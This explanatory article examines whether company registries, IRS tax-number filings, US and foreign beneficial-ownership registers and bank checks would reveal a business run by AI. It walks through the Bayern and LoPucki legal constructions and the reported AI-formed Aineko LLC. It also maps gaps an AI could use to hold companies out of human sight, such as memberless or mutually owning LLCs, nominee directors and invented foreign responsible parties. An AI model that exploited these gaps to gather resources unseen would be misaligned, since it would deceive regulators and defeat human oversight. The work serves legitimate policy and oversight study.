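# Would tax filings, company disclosure and financial surveillance reveal a business run by AI?

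## What it means for a company to be run by AI, and who might notice

A company is run by AI when an AI system makes its business decisions, such as what to sell and at what price, whom to hire, which bills to pay, and where to put the profit. It can otherwise be an ordinary company, with an entry on a state register, a tax number, a bank account and, usually, at least one person named in its papers. People disagree about whether the authorities would find out that an AI was making the decisions.

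The question matters most to people who worry that an AI system might gather money for goals nobody gave it. One hopeful argument is that someone would eventually notice that no human was in charge, because anyone who wants to make money through a company has to register it, file tax returns, satisfy a bank and, in larger firms, open the books to an auditor.

In *Algorithmic Entities*, the law professor LoPucki (2018) takes nearly the opposite view. Software on its own cannot lease an office, open a bank account or sue a customer who fails to pay. It could pretend to be a particular person, but that would require fraud, and the pretence may fail whenever someone asks to meet that person. A company is cheap and lawful to form, and it can send a different employee or lawyer to every meeting without anyone finding this odd. On LoPucki's account, the company gives the software an identity and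 hides the fact that it is software.

### The people in a company's papers

A company is a legal entity, which means it can own property, sign contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name. In a corporation, shareholders own the company and elect directors. The directors make the major decisions and appoint officers, such as a chief executive, to run the business day to day.

A limited liability company, or LLC, has a looser structure. Its owners, called members, may run it themselves or appoint managers, and one person can be both the only member and the only manager. Most of its internal rules are in an operating agreement, a private contract that the state normally never sees.

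A human need not fill any of these roles directly, since one LLC can be a member or manager of another. LoPucki tested this by forming a Delaware corporation, BA 230 Corporation, with a founding document under which an LLC would manage it in place of a board of directors. Delaware issued the charter. He then completed the corporation's annual franchise tax report for 2016 online without naming a director. The state took his payment and in August 2017 still listed the company as in good standing. AI did not run BA 230, and a filing office's acceptance is weaker evidence of what the law permits than a court ruling would be, but the case shows that Delaware accepted a tax report that named no human director.

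### How much of the deciding an AI does

A small online shop choosing a supplier could use AI in four ways. The owner may use it as a tool, asking it to compare shipping costs and then picking a supplier herself. She may let it propose a supplier and draft the contract, but read and understand the proposal and sometimes turn it down. She may sign whatever it puts in front of her, which makes her a nominal human, meaning a person who signs or lends a name without making or judging the decisions. Or the AI may place the order with no person involved.

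The shop is a human-supervised company as long as the owner understands the important decisions and can reject them, and sometimes does. Once she signs without judging the decisions, or nobody signs, it is an AI-directed company, whoever is named in its papers. The change from reading to merely signing is hard to detect, because an owner could stop reading contracts in a busy week without telling anyone, and her signature would look the same.

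LoPucki uses a stricter definition, under which an algorithm controls a company only if it makes the decisions without human participation and humans can no longer modify it. A company can meet this definition even if it has hired directors who carry out the algorithm's instructions. A company whose owner could rewrite the software but never looks at it does not meet the definition, though it is still AI-directed.

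It also matters whether the owner knows that an AI runs the company. In the willing-owner scenario, somebody forms a company in the usual way, puts an AI in charge and collects the profits. Arbel (2026) describes an "A-corp" of roughly this kind, which humans own and AIs run by design. Every name in the company's paperwork can be accurate, and if an investigator calls, the owner can explain the arrangement.

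In the no-owner scenario, an AI runs a company without any human owner's knowledge. It has invented a person, hired one under false pretences or hidden behind a chain of other companies. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) observes that property law has historically relied on traceability, the ability to connect a thing with its owner, and that AI systems that can copy themselves and trade independently complicate this.

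The hopeful argument is much stronger here than it is for a willing owner, who has not lied. A false statement, or a name that can't be traced to anyone, gives an investigator something to pursue.

### Bayern's companies without human members

Much of the legal debate concerns a case in between, in which a person deliberately sets up a company and then abandons it to software. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, began describing such companies in 2014. His *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* points out that business owners already let software calculate their pay by formulas that no human follows in detail, and that the result binds them if the operating agreement says so. *Company Law and Autonomous Systems*, by Bayern, Burri and colleagues, generalises this to the principle that an agreement can adopt the state or actions of any physical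 system as the acts of the company.

The members remain an obstacle, because they can ordinarily amend the agreement and take back control. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, removes them in four steps:

1. A founder registers an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder has the LLC adopt an operating agreement under which it does whatever a given software system determines.
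3. The founder transfers to the LLC the equipment and intellectual property that the system needs.
4. The founder withdraws, and the LLC has no members.

The obvious weakness of this arrangement, the zero-member LLC, is that LLC laws are written for companies with members. More than twenty US states base their laws on a model statute, the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, under which an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. New York allows 180 days. Bayern responds that both periods are defaults, which apply only if the operating agreement does not set a different rule.

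For readers who doubt this, Bayern offers a second construction that never leaves an LLC without a member. The founder registers two LLCs, A and B, and is the sole member of each. Both adopt operating agreements that defer to the software. The founder then has A admit B as a member and B admit A, and withdraws from both. Each LLC is now the other's only member. Corporation statutes commonly stop a subsidiary from voting shares in its parent, but the typical LLC statute has no such rule, and Bayern notes that neither LLC would need to vote.

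In another of his arrangements, the LLC has human members but they have no power. He imagines 1,000 people, chosen more or less at random and each paid a small sum to join. The LLC's agreement requires 990 of them to approve any new business decision or any change to the rules, and 20 of them are paid extra to vote no every time. All 1,000 names would be genuine, though none of these people would make the company's decisions. More crudely, somebody could form an LLC with no real member and write down a false name.

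Scherer (2018), in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues*, rejects the zero-member LLC. According to Bayern, Scherer relies on statutory definitions. New York defines an LLC as an organisation of one or more persons, so on this argument an LLC that loses its last member is no longer an LLC. Scherer also argues that the statutes refer throughout to members and managers who run the company, which implies that some must exist, and that a court would in any case treat a company with nobody in it as an absurd result that no legislature intended. LoPucki cites earlier essays in which Scherer argued that memberless LLCs can last only briefly. LoPucki calls Bayern's reading of the statutes questionable, but accepts that the pair of LLCs would work.

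Bayern's 2019 reply relies largely on the text of the statutes. He argues that a definition does not override a law's working provisions. New York's definition applies "unless the context otherwise requires", and another section of the same law provides for periods without members. The model act defines a member-managed LLC as one that is not manager-managed, so every LLC meets the requirement to be one or the other. Virginia lets an LLC come into existence with no members and sets no default deadline for finding one. Even if a court found that an LLC had dissolved, that would only begin a winding-up period, which can last for years and during which the company still exists and can sue.

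These points strongly support the claim that a memberless LLC can exist, but give weaker support to the claim that one can trade indefinitely. The statutes that allow it are mostly meant for "shelf" companies, which somebody forms in advance and keeps until a buyer comes along, and Bayern concedes that these differ from a business that software runs permanently. German lawyers have debated the memberless company since 1915, and according to Bayern and colleagues, the prevailing opinion is that it can exist only in transition towards dissolution. But US states generally leave a company's internal governance to the law of the state that chartered it, so one accommodating state might be enough to allow such a business. Vermont authorised LLCs that use blockchain technology for their governance, other states have since gone further towards management by algorithm, and a Delaware draft would create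 a company form for AI management.

Despite this dispute, LoPucki's newspaper column *Algorithmic entities* (April 2018) reports a scholarly consensus that anyone may lawfully put an algorithm in control of a company. That overstates the agreement about companies with no human members. The claim is safer for the simpler case in which an owner stays on and lets the software decide, and Bayern thinks that one cooperating human would achieve nearly everything his constructions achieve.

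His practical reply bears more directly on detection. Suppose an LLC run by a robot buys a house for $350,000, and eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours learn that a robot runs the LLC. It is unclear who could sue or on what grounds, since the seller received the full price. The LLC did not have to show its operating agreement at the sale, so the question may not have come up then. A challenger would have to discover the arrangement and prove it, and the people behind it could meanwhile rewrite the agreement or misdescribe it. Even if Scherer is right about the law, such a company might operate for years because nobody had reason to ask a court about it.

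### LoPucki's case that governments cannot tell

LoPucki blames four features of company law. Software can lawfully have exclusive control of most kinds of company in most countries. A company can move to another legal regime cheaply, often without moving its business. Governments, especially in the United States, do not know who controls the companies they charter. States and countries also compete to sell charters, so one that tightened its rules would mostly lose customers to the others.

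His evidence is best on the third of these. A Delaware corporation had to name an incorporator and a registered agent (someone to receive legal papers) to the state, and give that agent a human contact. None of them needed to know who owned it. He also reports two experiments by J.C. Sharman. In one, Sharman and colleagues sent 7,462 requests for anonymous companies to 3,773 firms that set up companies for clients, in 181 countries. Almost half the firms did not ask for proper identification, and 22 percent asked for no identity documents at all. In the other, Sharman obtained a Nevada corporation with a hired director and hired shareholders, then opened an online account for it at one of the five largest US banks using a scan of a driving licence that showed an old address. That result was published in 2011 and is weak evidence about bank checks today, but it shows that a company could once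 be registered and get an account at a large bank with very little known about the person behind it.

Some of LoPucki's pessimism is also out of date. He thought a US law requiring companies to disclose their owners was not viable, and cited an estimate that one such bill had a 1 percent chance of passing. Congress passed such a law, the Corporate Transparency Act, in 2021, though its limits matter a good deal here.

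The same article also makes a fairly concrete version of the hopeful argument. If every company had to name its beneficial owners, the natural persons who ultimately own or control it, an AI-run company would have to disclose that it was run by AI or falsely name a human. Investigators could then ask whether the named person plausibly ran the business. LoPucki writes that front men usually confess when the police come, citing *The Puppet Masters* (2011), a study by Emile van der Does de Willebois and colleagues of how corrupt people hide stolen assets.

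This mechanism is real, but it works only if somebody already suspects the company, since the confession comes after the police arrive. The finding also concerns amateur front men and excludes professional service providers, who sell this kind of help. LoPucki describes a large trade in nominee directors, who agree to act on instructions from an "authorized person" and resign on request. The busiest have each held more than 4,000 directorships. Such a nominee may not know that the instructions come from software. A willing owner who is asked whether she controls her company can truthfully say that she does, at least in the sense that she could dismiss the AI tomorrow.

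Bayern and LoPucki disagree mostly about whether any of this is alarming. Bayern thinks the absence of a human adds little, because software with a single willing collaborator can already do much the same things, and that harmful conduct should be dealt with directly. LoPucki answers that software without a collaborator would be more ruthless, could not be deterred by prison and could copy itself into new companies within hours. But if Bayern is right about the willing collaborator, detection gets harder, because a company that has one is the easiest kind to set up and makes the fewest false statements in its papers.

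### Names, sums and decisions

A filing can record a name, an amount of money or how a decision was made. Company registries mostly collect names. Tax offices collect names and amounts, and banks see both, along with the pattern of transactions. Auditors check amounts and sometimes ask who approved a payment and how.

A name links a person to a company but doesn't show what that person does there. Bayern's 1,000 members would all pass an identity check. Reported sums don't show this either. A shop that makes $100,000 in profit reports $100,000 whether its owner or a piece of software chose the stock.

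Strange names and sums can still make an official curious. LoPucki notes that two companies that own each other would be easier to find in countries where the government keeps ownership records. But human directors also arrange circular ownership to protect their jobs, so an official who found it would have reason to ask whether an AI runs the companies, without yet knowing the answer.

Only a record of how decisions were made would be direct evidence of whether an AI runs a company. It would have to show who saw a proposal, whether they understood it, and whether they had the power to reject it and ever used that power. The company would have to produce most of that record, and an AI capable of running the business could presumably write convincing minutes, so an outsider would need some independent way to check them.

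## Aineko LLC: the people who must be named to form a company and get a tax number

At the start of May 2026, ClawBank, a project by the software developer Justice Conder, said that its AI agent Manfred had set up a company in Ohio called Aineko LLC. An AI agent is a program that carries out a task in many steps by operating other software. Manfred reportedly also used the website of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, to get the company an employer identification number (EIN), which a business needs to file federal tax returns.

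*Manfred Has an EIN* (2026), a blog post by the blockchain firm BlockEden.xyz, reports the claim that Manfred submitted Form SS-4, the EIN application, through the IRS's online portal and received the number in seconds. Manfred is then said to have opened a federally insured deposit account in the LLC's name and set up a cryptocurrency wallet, with trading due to start by the end of May. Conder had built ClawBank through Fraction Software LLC, in Kent, Ohio.

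There is little outside evidence for any of this. Gadget Review's *AI Agent Files Its Own Company Papers and Opened a Crypto Wallet* presents the formation as the developers' claim, and quotes Conder's qualification that it was a first "to the company's knowledge". Rentier Digital's *An AI Just Got a Bank Account*, another blog post, says that Conder let Manfred run the whole process by itself. That doesn't establish who signed the state papers as organizer, or who is named on the tax application as the responsible party, the individual who controls the company. Anyone can look up the state papers, but the IRS generally keeps tax filings confidential, so an outsider can't check who the responsible party is.

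The rules do narrow down what those papers can contain, if the company and its tax number are real.

### The Ohio filing

To form an LLC in Ohio, one or more persons sign articles of organization and deliver them to the secretary of state. The Ohio Revised Code's *Section 1706.16 Articles of organization* (2021) requires the articles to give the company's name and the name and street address of its statutory agent, Ohio's term for a registered agent. Some LLCs must also include an additional statement, but everything else is optional. The articles need not mention an owner or a manager.

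Whoever signs the articles is the organizer, and the organizer need not be human. The code's *Section 1706.01 Limited liability company definitions* (2021) lists individuals, companies, trusts and nominees as persons. Software is not on the list, so Manfred itself could not have been the organizer, but Fraction Software LLC could have been. Under the code, an electronic symbol or process also counts as a signature if the signer intends it to authenticate the document. An agent could presumably sign this way for an organizer who had authorized it, and the filing would look the same as one typed by a person.

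The statutory agent is somewhat harder to fake. Under the code's *Section 1706.09 Legal agents of limited liability companies*, the agent must be a person living in Ohio or a firm with a business address there, and the secretary of state may not accept articles without the agent's signed consent. If the company later fails to keep an agent, the secretary sends a notice and cancels its articles unless the company fixes the problem within 30 days or any extension. The company's owner can be the agent if she lives in Ohio, and many firms do the job for a fee. A hired firm only passes on legal papers and doesn't need to know who sets the company's prices.

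These provisions rely on penalties and don't require the secretary of state to check anyone's identity. Under *Section 1706.174 Incorrect or inaccurate records* (2021), anyone who signs a filing affirms, under penalty for falsification, that its facts are true in all material respects. A person who loses money by relying on a false filing can recover it from a signer who knew it was false. These rules could catch someone who forged an agent's consent, but not an undisclosed AI, because the articles don't state who runs the company and so can't be false about it.

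### Form SS-4 and the responsible party

Naming a human becomes compulsory when the company applies for a tax number. The IRS's *Instructions for Form SS-4* (2025) require every applicant to name a responsible party, defined as whoever ultimately owns the entity or has "ultimate effective control" of it. This person should have enough control over the company's money and assets, or enough of a claim to them, to direct the company in practice and decide where its funds go. Unless the applicant is a government body, the responsible party must be a natural person, and the form requires that person's Social Security number or individual taxpayer number.

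The IRS tightened this rule in stages. By 2012 it had barred applicants from naming nominees, people who lend their names while a company is being set up. An archived page from that year, *Responsible Parties and Nominees*, explains that nominees kept the IRS from learning who owned a company and made it easier not to pay tax. The responsible party could still be another entity then, but in December 2017 the IRS released revised instructions requiring an individual, as the law firm Dickinson Wright reported. The IRS now rejects the form if an LLC enters another company's number on the responsible party line. Bayern's pair of LLCs, each the only member of the other, would therefore have trouble filling in this line honestly.

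The online application works only if the company's principal officer or owner has a valid taxpayer number. If Manfred really got Aineko's EIN in seconds through the portal, the application almost certainly contained a human's name and number, even if no human typed them. Conder is the obvious candidate, though no public document confirms it. ClawBank might instead have applied as a third-party designee, someone the applicant authorizes to answer questions about the form and receive the number. If so, it should have a copy of the form signed by the responsible party, which designees who file online must keep, according to the State of Connecticut's *IRS Information*. Publishing that copy would largely settle who signed.

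The checks on the named person are modest. According to the IRS's staff manual, *Assigning Employer Identification Numbers (EINs)* (2026), the online system refuses an EIN to certain types of company if a search finds a date of death for that person. Staff who take applications by telephone compare the responsible party's details with IRS records. Each responsible party can receive only one EIN per business day. Examiners also watch for frivolous applications, such as those with long nonsensical names, and can pass suspicious ones on as leads.

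Under the manual, staff should not refuse an EIN merely because the company has not yet registered with its state. They ask for proof of registration only if they have a specific reason, for instance if the company seems to duplicate an existing one. There is no minimum age, although for a child's application staff also record a parent's or guardian's number. The IRS has redacted parts of the manual, so there may be stronger checks. The published checks would stop an application in a dead person's name, but they might well let through one that used a living person's stolen details.

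The check on foreigners looks even weaker. A responsible party who has no US taxpayer number and cannot get one may write "foreign" or "N/A" instead, which leaves an examiner no US number to match with the name. Such a person can't use the online form, so an LLC based in the United States would have to apply by fax, which takes about four business days, or by mail, which takes about four weeks. An AI inventing an owner would still probably do better with a foreigner than with an American.

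A false answer on Form SS-4 can bring penalties. In its current *Responsible parties and nominees*, the IRS also tells any company that has listed a nominee to correct the entry and identify its real responsible party. Both the penalties and the correction depend on somebody finding out that the answer was false.

### Whether the person named decides anything

The shop owner who signs whatever her AI puts in front of her would be the responsible party under the IRS's definition if her shop were an LLC. She owns the shop and could empty its bank account or switch off the AI at any time. The definition depends on the control she has, whether or not she uses it, so naming anyone else would be wrong.

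The ban on nominees therefore covers fewer people than one might hope. The IRS defines a nominee as someone who has limited authority to act while an entity is being formed, and little or no control over its assets. A student who lends his name for $200 fits that description. The shop owner runs the business only in name, but she is not a nominee because the money is hers.

Nothing else on the form would give her away. It covers the company's name and address, line of business, number of LLC members and expected number of employees, which can be zero. No line covers who sets prices or approves contracts, or what software the company uses.

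The rule matters more once the human has given up control in law as well as in practice. The IRS gives the example of a child who is entitled to an entity's property but is not its responsible party, because the child has no authority to direct the entity. An owner might be in much the same position if she had signed an operating agreement that left her only the profits, with no power to overrule the software. The company might then have nobody it could truthfully name as its responsible party.

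Bayern's memberless LLC runs into this problem later. When the founder applies for the EIN, she is still the only member and can truthfully name herself as the responsible party. Once she withdraws, the company has 60 days to report a change of responsible party on Form 8822-B, and the replacement must also be a natural person who controls the company. If software controls it, no such person exists, so the company must either name someone falsely or not file the form.

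That supports the hopeful argument up to a point, since a company with no human behind it can't keep its IRS record both current and true. But the IRS relies mainly on the company to report the change. If the company reports nothing, the founder's name stays on file, and the record may look normal until someone contacts her.

If a willing owner stops reading what she signs, the company becomes AI-directed, but she is still its responsible party, so there is no change to report.

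So the claim that AI control must surface when a company forms is wrong if the company has a willing human owner and only partly right if it doesn't. The EIN application does name a person whom an investigator can telephone, which is useful once there is a reason to investigate. If that person has never heard of the company, that is good evidence that something is wrong, but a human identity thief would leave the same evidence.

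### Directors and managers

Corporations face a stricter rule than LLCs. Section 141(b) of the Delaware General Corporation Law requires every director to be a natural person, and the Model Business Corporation Act, a template that many US states follow, also requires directors to be individuals. In the United Kingdom, section 155 of the Companies Act 2006 requires a company to have at least one director who is a natural person, but the other directors may be companies.

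*Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?* (Rhee 2024) reports that a corporation's managers must generally be natural persons, while other kinds of firm may have legal persons, such as companies, as managers. Ohio lets companies manage LLCs, because its law defines a manager as any person with authority to run all or part of the business who has agreed to serve, and "person" has the same broad meaning as it does for organizers. Software can't be a manager itself, so a company would have to hold the title for it, or an operating agreement of the kind Bayern describes would have to bind the LLC to follow the software's output.

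Rhee thinks the law should keep this division if it ever grants AI systems legal personhood. He would let them manage private firms that are not corporations, but keep them off corporate boards because corporations can do more damage to outsiders. This distinction would be sensible if the rule for corporations ensured that humans ran them.

Section 141(b) requires a corporation's directors to be human, but it doesn't ensure that they manage the company. Directors do have a reason to pay attention, because they owe duties to the company and can be sued for neglecting them. But LoPucki's nominee directors, who each hold thousands of directorships, would satisfy the rule as long as they were human, and nobody can seriously manage 4,000 companies. Delaware also lets a corporation's founding document provide for management by someone other than a board. LoPucki used that option to form BA 230,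 a corporation with an LLC in place of its directors.

### Formation services for AI agents

Aineko was one developer's demonstration, but commercial services were already moving toward forming companies through AI agents. On 30 April 2026, the day before Manfred's reported filing, doola (2026) announced that people could form a Wyoming LLC within a conversation with an AI agent. The agent collects the details and passes them to doola, which sets up US businesses for founders around the world. The founder then gets a link to pay, and does not need a US Social Security number.

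Meow, which offers business bank accounts, went further four weeks later. In *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company*, Arvanaghi (2026) says that an agent can form an LLC, a corporation or a partnership in any US state, open a checking account, issue a company card and send the first invoice, all in one conversation. Arvanaghi proposes that each agent could run its own LLC, but does not say who signs the articles or who is named on Form SS-4, though the IRS's rules apply to these companies as to any other.

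The human checks that Meow describes mostly concern money. By default, an agent cannot move funds on its own. The customer decides whether to allow wires and other transfers, sets daily and per-transaction limits, and completes sensitive actions through a secure link. Meow records the agent's actions in the same log as human ones. These checks help protect against an agent's expensive mistakes, but they are weaker evidence that a person runs the business, because a customer could set generous limits on the first day and never check the account again. The log might help an investigator work out who approved a payment, but it wouldn't show whether that person understood what the payment was for.

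The IRS's limit of one EIN a day would slow the software LoPucki fears, which copies itself into new companies within hours. An agent using one person's name would have to wait a business day for each new tax number or find more names. One owner could still collect about 250 a year, and under the IRS manual, staff are to keep assigning them as long as the applications are complete, make sense and don't duplicate one another. Anyone who searched for a name would notice if it appeared on dozens of new LLCs, but a landlord who puts every building in a separate company would leave a similar record.

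## The Corporate Transparency Act: a register of owners and its limits

From January 2024 the Corporate Transparency Act, which LoPucki had thought would never pass, required most small American companies to report their beneficial owners to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US Treasury's financial crime bureau. The report had to list everyone who owned a large share of the company or had substantial control over it, whereas the tax number application asks for only one responsible party. Aineko would have had to file this report if Manfred had formed the company two years earlier, but by May 2026 FinCEN had exempted every company formed in the United States.

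### What companies had to report

The act covered corporations, LLCs and similar entities created by filing a document with a state office, as well as foreign companies registered to do business in a state. The U.S. Code's *Beneficial ownership information reporting requirements* defines a beneficial owner as an individual who owns or controls at least 25 percent of the company, or who exercises "substantial control" over it. Each company had to report every such person's name, date of birth, address and a number from a passport, driving licence or similar document.

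FinCEN's *Small Entity Compliance Guide* (2025) lists four ways a person can have substantial control of a company: being a senior officer, having the power to appoint or remove senior officers or most of the board, directing or substantially influencing important decisions, or controlling the company in some other way. The company did not have to report which test a person met, so the register would not have shown whether that person ran the business or only held shares in it.

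Companies formed from 2024 onwards also had to name the individual who filed the formation papers or was mainly responsible for filing them. Software is not an individual, so Aineko would probably have had to name whoever set Manfred to work.

The act exempted 23 kinds of entity, such as banks, insurers and public companies. According to the GAO, which audits the government for Congress, this was largely because they already answered to a regulator or reported similar information elsewhere. One exemption covered any company with more than 20 full-time employees in the United States, more than $5 million in annual US sales and a physical office there. An AI-directed company with few employees would therefore have had to keep reporting, even if it made $50 million. But subsidiaries wholly owned by most kinds of exempt company were also exempt, so a large manufacturer could have put an AI in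 charge of a small trading subsidiary without reporting anything about it.

Anyone who wilfully filed a false report or failed to file one could face a civil penalty of up to $500 a day, a fine of up to $10,000 and two years in prison. The database was never public, and FinCEN shared its contents only with authorized users.

### Whom an AI-directed company would have named

The shop owner who signs whatever her AI puts in front of her would have been easy to report. If her shop were an LLC, she would have qualified as its sole owner whether or not she read what she signed, and her report would have looked the same as one from an owner who studies every contract. If it were a corporation, being its president would have been enough to make her reportable, because the rules treat every senior officer as having substantial control.

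The act excludes nominees, but only those acting "on behalf of another individual". On a literal reading, the exclusion doesn't apply to a president who fronts for software, because software is not an individual. The company could therefore truthfully report her as its beneficial owner.

It is harder to say whether a company could ever have truthfully reported that it had no beneficial owner. FinCEN wrote that it expected every reporting company to be under the substantial control of at least one individual, and so to have someone to name. Bayern's constructions are counterexamples, if they work. An LLC with no members has no owners, and if it also has no officers and nobody can overrule the software, no individual controls it either. The same is true of his two LLCs that own each other. If his 1,000 paid members had equal shares, each would hold 0.1 percent, too little to be reported as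 an owner. But whoever pays 20 of them to vote no might well have substantial control, since 11 votes are enough to block any change.

A more ordinary company could also have had an empty list of beneficial owners. Suppose five friends each own 20 percent of an LLC, below the 25 percent threshold, and their operating agreement leaves every decision to an AI. If the LLC has no officers and no single friend can change the arrangement, it arguably has no beneficial owner, although five people know all about it and share the profits. FinCEN could reasonably have replied that each friend's vote was a substantial influence, because its definition is broad.

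The same breadth makes it difficult for a founder to stay out of the report. Someone who can still rewrite the AI's instructions has substantial influence over its decisions, even if she never uses it. A company could therefore honestly name nobody only if every human had given up that power, which is close to LoPucki's strict definition of a company controlled by an algorithm. Such a company would have had to give FinCEN either an answer it did not expect or a false one. This is roughly the choice LoPucki hoped for, though a willing owner would not have faced it.

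### How FinCEN took US companies out

In December 2024, a few weeks before the deadline for existing companies to report their owners, a federal court in Texas blocked the act nationwide. A series of court orders then alternately reinstated and suspended the requirement until February 2025. On 2 March the Treasury announced that it would not enforce the act against US citizens or domestic companies.

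FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision and Deadline Extension* (2025), the interim rule of 26 March, then removed domestic companies from the definition of a reporting company. The act lets the Treasury exempt a class of entities if their reports would not serve the public interest and would not be highly useful to investigators. FinCEN used this power to exempt every company formed in the United States, mainly because of the cost. It had earlier estimated the labour cost of first-year reports at $21.7 billion, and it argued that the vast majority of small businesses were legitimate.

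A final rule took effect on 14 August 2026. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's announcement, *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026), called the exemption permanent and said FinCEN would delete what US persons had already reported. US companies had filed about 15 million reports, according to CBS News' *Musk said he'd "look into" a corporate disclosure law*. FinCEN plans to finish deleting them by February 2027, according to the National Law Review's *States Challenge FinCEN's Corporate Transparency Act Exemptions*.

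Foreign companies registered in a US state must still report, but only their foreign owners. If all of such a company's beneficial owners are American, it now lawfully reports no owners, a response FinCEN once expected never to receive. A coalition of states is suing over the rules, which it says cut the number of reporting companies from more than 32 million to fewer than 30,000. Land Line's *BOI reporting* describes another of the states' complaints, that a foreign company can avoid the remaining duty by doing its American business through a US subsidiary. An AI that wanted to hide behind an invented foreigner would presumably avoid reporting in a similar way, by forming an LLC in Wyoming or Ohio from the start.

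The act is still law. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld it in December 2025, and MLex's *Corporate Transparency Act cases declined by US Supreme Court* reports that the Supreme Court refused to hear two challenges at the start of its 2026 term. The government defended the act in one of those cases while exempting nearly everyone it covered. According to the National Law Review's *Corporate Transparency Act Update*, the government's lawyers acknowledged that a future administration could withdraw the exemptions.

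The states' lawsuit might bring reporting back sooner. On 27 October 2026 the attorneys general of 20 states and the District of Columbia asked a federal court in Oregon to overturn both rules and stop the deletion. US companies remain exempt in the meantime, and it is unclear whether FinCEN has begun deleting records, according to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN's Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*. Congress could settle the matter by amending the act. A bill to repeal it has been pending since January 2025, but according to Dickinson Wright's *Is The Corporate Transparency Act Making A Comeback* (2026), an amendment is unlikely before this Congress ends in January 2027.

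Two local prosecutors, from Minnesota and Arizona, have brought a separate suit, and their argument applies well to AI-directed companies. According to CBS News, they argue that the government has to collect owners' names before anyone is suspicious, because investigators cannot know in advance which companies will need scrutiny. Otherwise, they say, investigators must subpoena one bank after another to learn who is behind a shell company. FinCEN's register would rarely have led anyone to suspect that an AI was in charge, but it would have given an investigator who already suspected this a person to question.

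### New York, the UK and the EU

The National Law Review's *FinCEN Final Rule Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for US Companies* points out that states can still ask for owners' names. New York does so under its LLC Transparency Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, but that act borrows its definition of a reporting company from the federal act. In December 2025 Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed a bill that would have given New York its own definition. The state began 2026 applying its act only to LLCs formed outside the United States and authorized to do business in New York, so LLCs formed in New York or any other state do not have to report their owners under it.

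The UK has moved in the other direction. Since 18 November 2025, its company registry, Companies House, has required new directors and new "people with significant control" (roughly the UK's term for beneficial owners) to verify their identity. Existing directors and owners came under the rule in stages over the following year, and Companies House estimated that six to seven million people would have to verify in all. They can do so online, by matching their face to a passport or other photo document, or through an authorized agent such as an accountant.

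This makes it considerably harder to invent a director, or to use a stranger's stolen details, than to get a name past the published checks on a US tax number. An AI with no human collaborator would have to defeat the face check or persuade a real person to take it. The shop owner, though, could verify herself in a few minutes and go back to signing whatever the AI sent her. Companies House would then know that she exists and is the person named in the company's papers, but it would know no more than before about who chooses her suppliers.

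A UK company can also state on the register that it has no registrable person if no one meets the ownership or control tests. Both the five friends with 20 percent each and five siblings who run a bakery themselves might lawfully make this statement, so an official would learn very little about AI from it. The company's compulsory human director would still have to verify his or her own identity.

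EU countries keep their own ownership registers under common rules. The EU's Court of Justice struck down general public access to them in 2022, and outsiders such as journalists now have to show a legitimate interest. Under a regulation that applies from July 2027, a beneficial owner is anyone who holds at least 25 percent of a company or controls it by other means. A company that can't identify such a person must say so, justify this and name its senior managers instead. This rule would probably reveal more about an ownerless AI-directed company than the US act would have, because the company would have to explain why it couldn't name a beneficial owner, but it still relies on the assumption that the senior managers run the company.

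### Knobel's four scenarios

All of these laws look for a human who owns or controls the company. Andres Knobel, the lead beneficial ownership researcher at the Tax Justice Network, a group that campaigns against financial secrecy, has asked whom a company should name when an AI is in control. The Tax Justice Network's *When AI runs a company, who is the beneficial owner* (2025) sets out his four scenarios:

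1. A human controls the company but uses AI to fake the identity on its papers.
2. A human controls the company and AI automates the registration, perhaps of many companies at once.
3. A human registers the company and lets only AI control it.
4. AI both registers and controls the company.

Knobel doesn't think fake identities or mass registration are very new, because the first work much like nominees and the second resembles the trade in shelf companies. He also sets aside simple automation, such as a program that buys gold below one price and sells it above another, because the human who wrote the rules still controls the result.

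The shop owner is in the third scenario. Knobel argues that a founder with no technical background, who only paid for an AI's services, could not reasonably count as the beneficial owner on the basis of control, because she has no real influence over the company's decisions. The law might still count her because she owns the company. His argument about control seems hasty, because a founder who can cancel the AI's subscription has power over the whole business even if she can't predict a single purchase. FinCEN's test counted the power to remove a senior officer as substantial control.

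In the fourth scenario, somebody asks an AI to make money, and the AI decides by itself to set up a company. The person who made the request may own no part of the company and may not know it exists. Knobel proposes extending the definition of a beneficial owner to any human who benefits from an AI-controlled company, especially financially. Colombia already treats the right to receive dividends as a form of beneficial ownership. Registers would then have to collect details of a company's assets, bank accounts and payments, as well as a copy of the beneficial owner's passport.

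This would help find a person who takes the profits through consulting fees or loans without holding shares. It would add little for the shop owner, who is already on the register. It also fails in the case people worry about most, where an AI keeps the profits in the company to pursue a goal of its own. There might then be no one whose benefits distinguish them from a supplier or customer.

Knobel's second article, ACAMS Today's *AI, human accountability and company ownership* (2025), proposes that every company have at least one human who is legally accountable for it, preferably a resident of the country where it is formed. That person would prove their identity face to face, for example at a bank or police station, and countries would suspend online formation until they could tell real video from fabricated video. The check would apply again whenever ownership changed, so that an AI couldn't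 avoid it by buying a shelf company. This would be a large change in the EU, where member states must offer online formation for at least private limited companies. Forming one in Estonia can take less than two hours.

Both proposals go further than the international standard. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets the rules against money laundering that most countries follow. Its Recommendation 24 asks countries to ensure that their authorities can promptly get adequate, accurate and up-to-date information about the natural persons who own or control companies. It doesn't require companies to be formed face to face or to have a resident human. *Beneficial Ownership of Bank Accounts & Exchange of Information* (Knobel, 2026) summarises the steps that the FATF sets for banks, which don't include a separate test of who benefits from a company. A bank looks first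 for anyone with 25 percent of the shares, then for anyone who controls the company by other means, and names a senior manager if it finds neither. If an AI directed a company with scattered shareholders, the first two steps would identify no one, and the bank would record a senior manager.

Repeating the identity check at every change of ownership would cause real trouble for Bayern's memberless LLC, since the founder's withdrawal would leave nobody to send to the police station. But an AI could still hire someone to go. Knobel accepts that such a nominee might be involved only in name, and his proposal depends more on making nominees liable than on making them run the company. Liability might lead them to charge more for the use of their names and give them a reason to ask what the company was doing.

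## Wyoming, Tennessee and Utah: companies that may be managed by an algorithm

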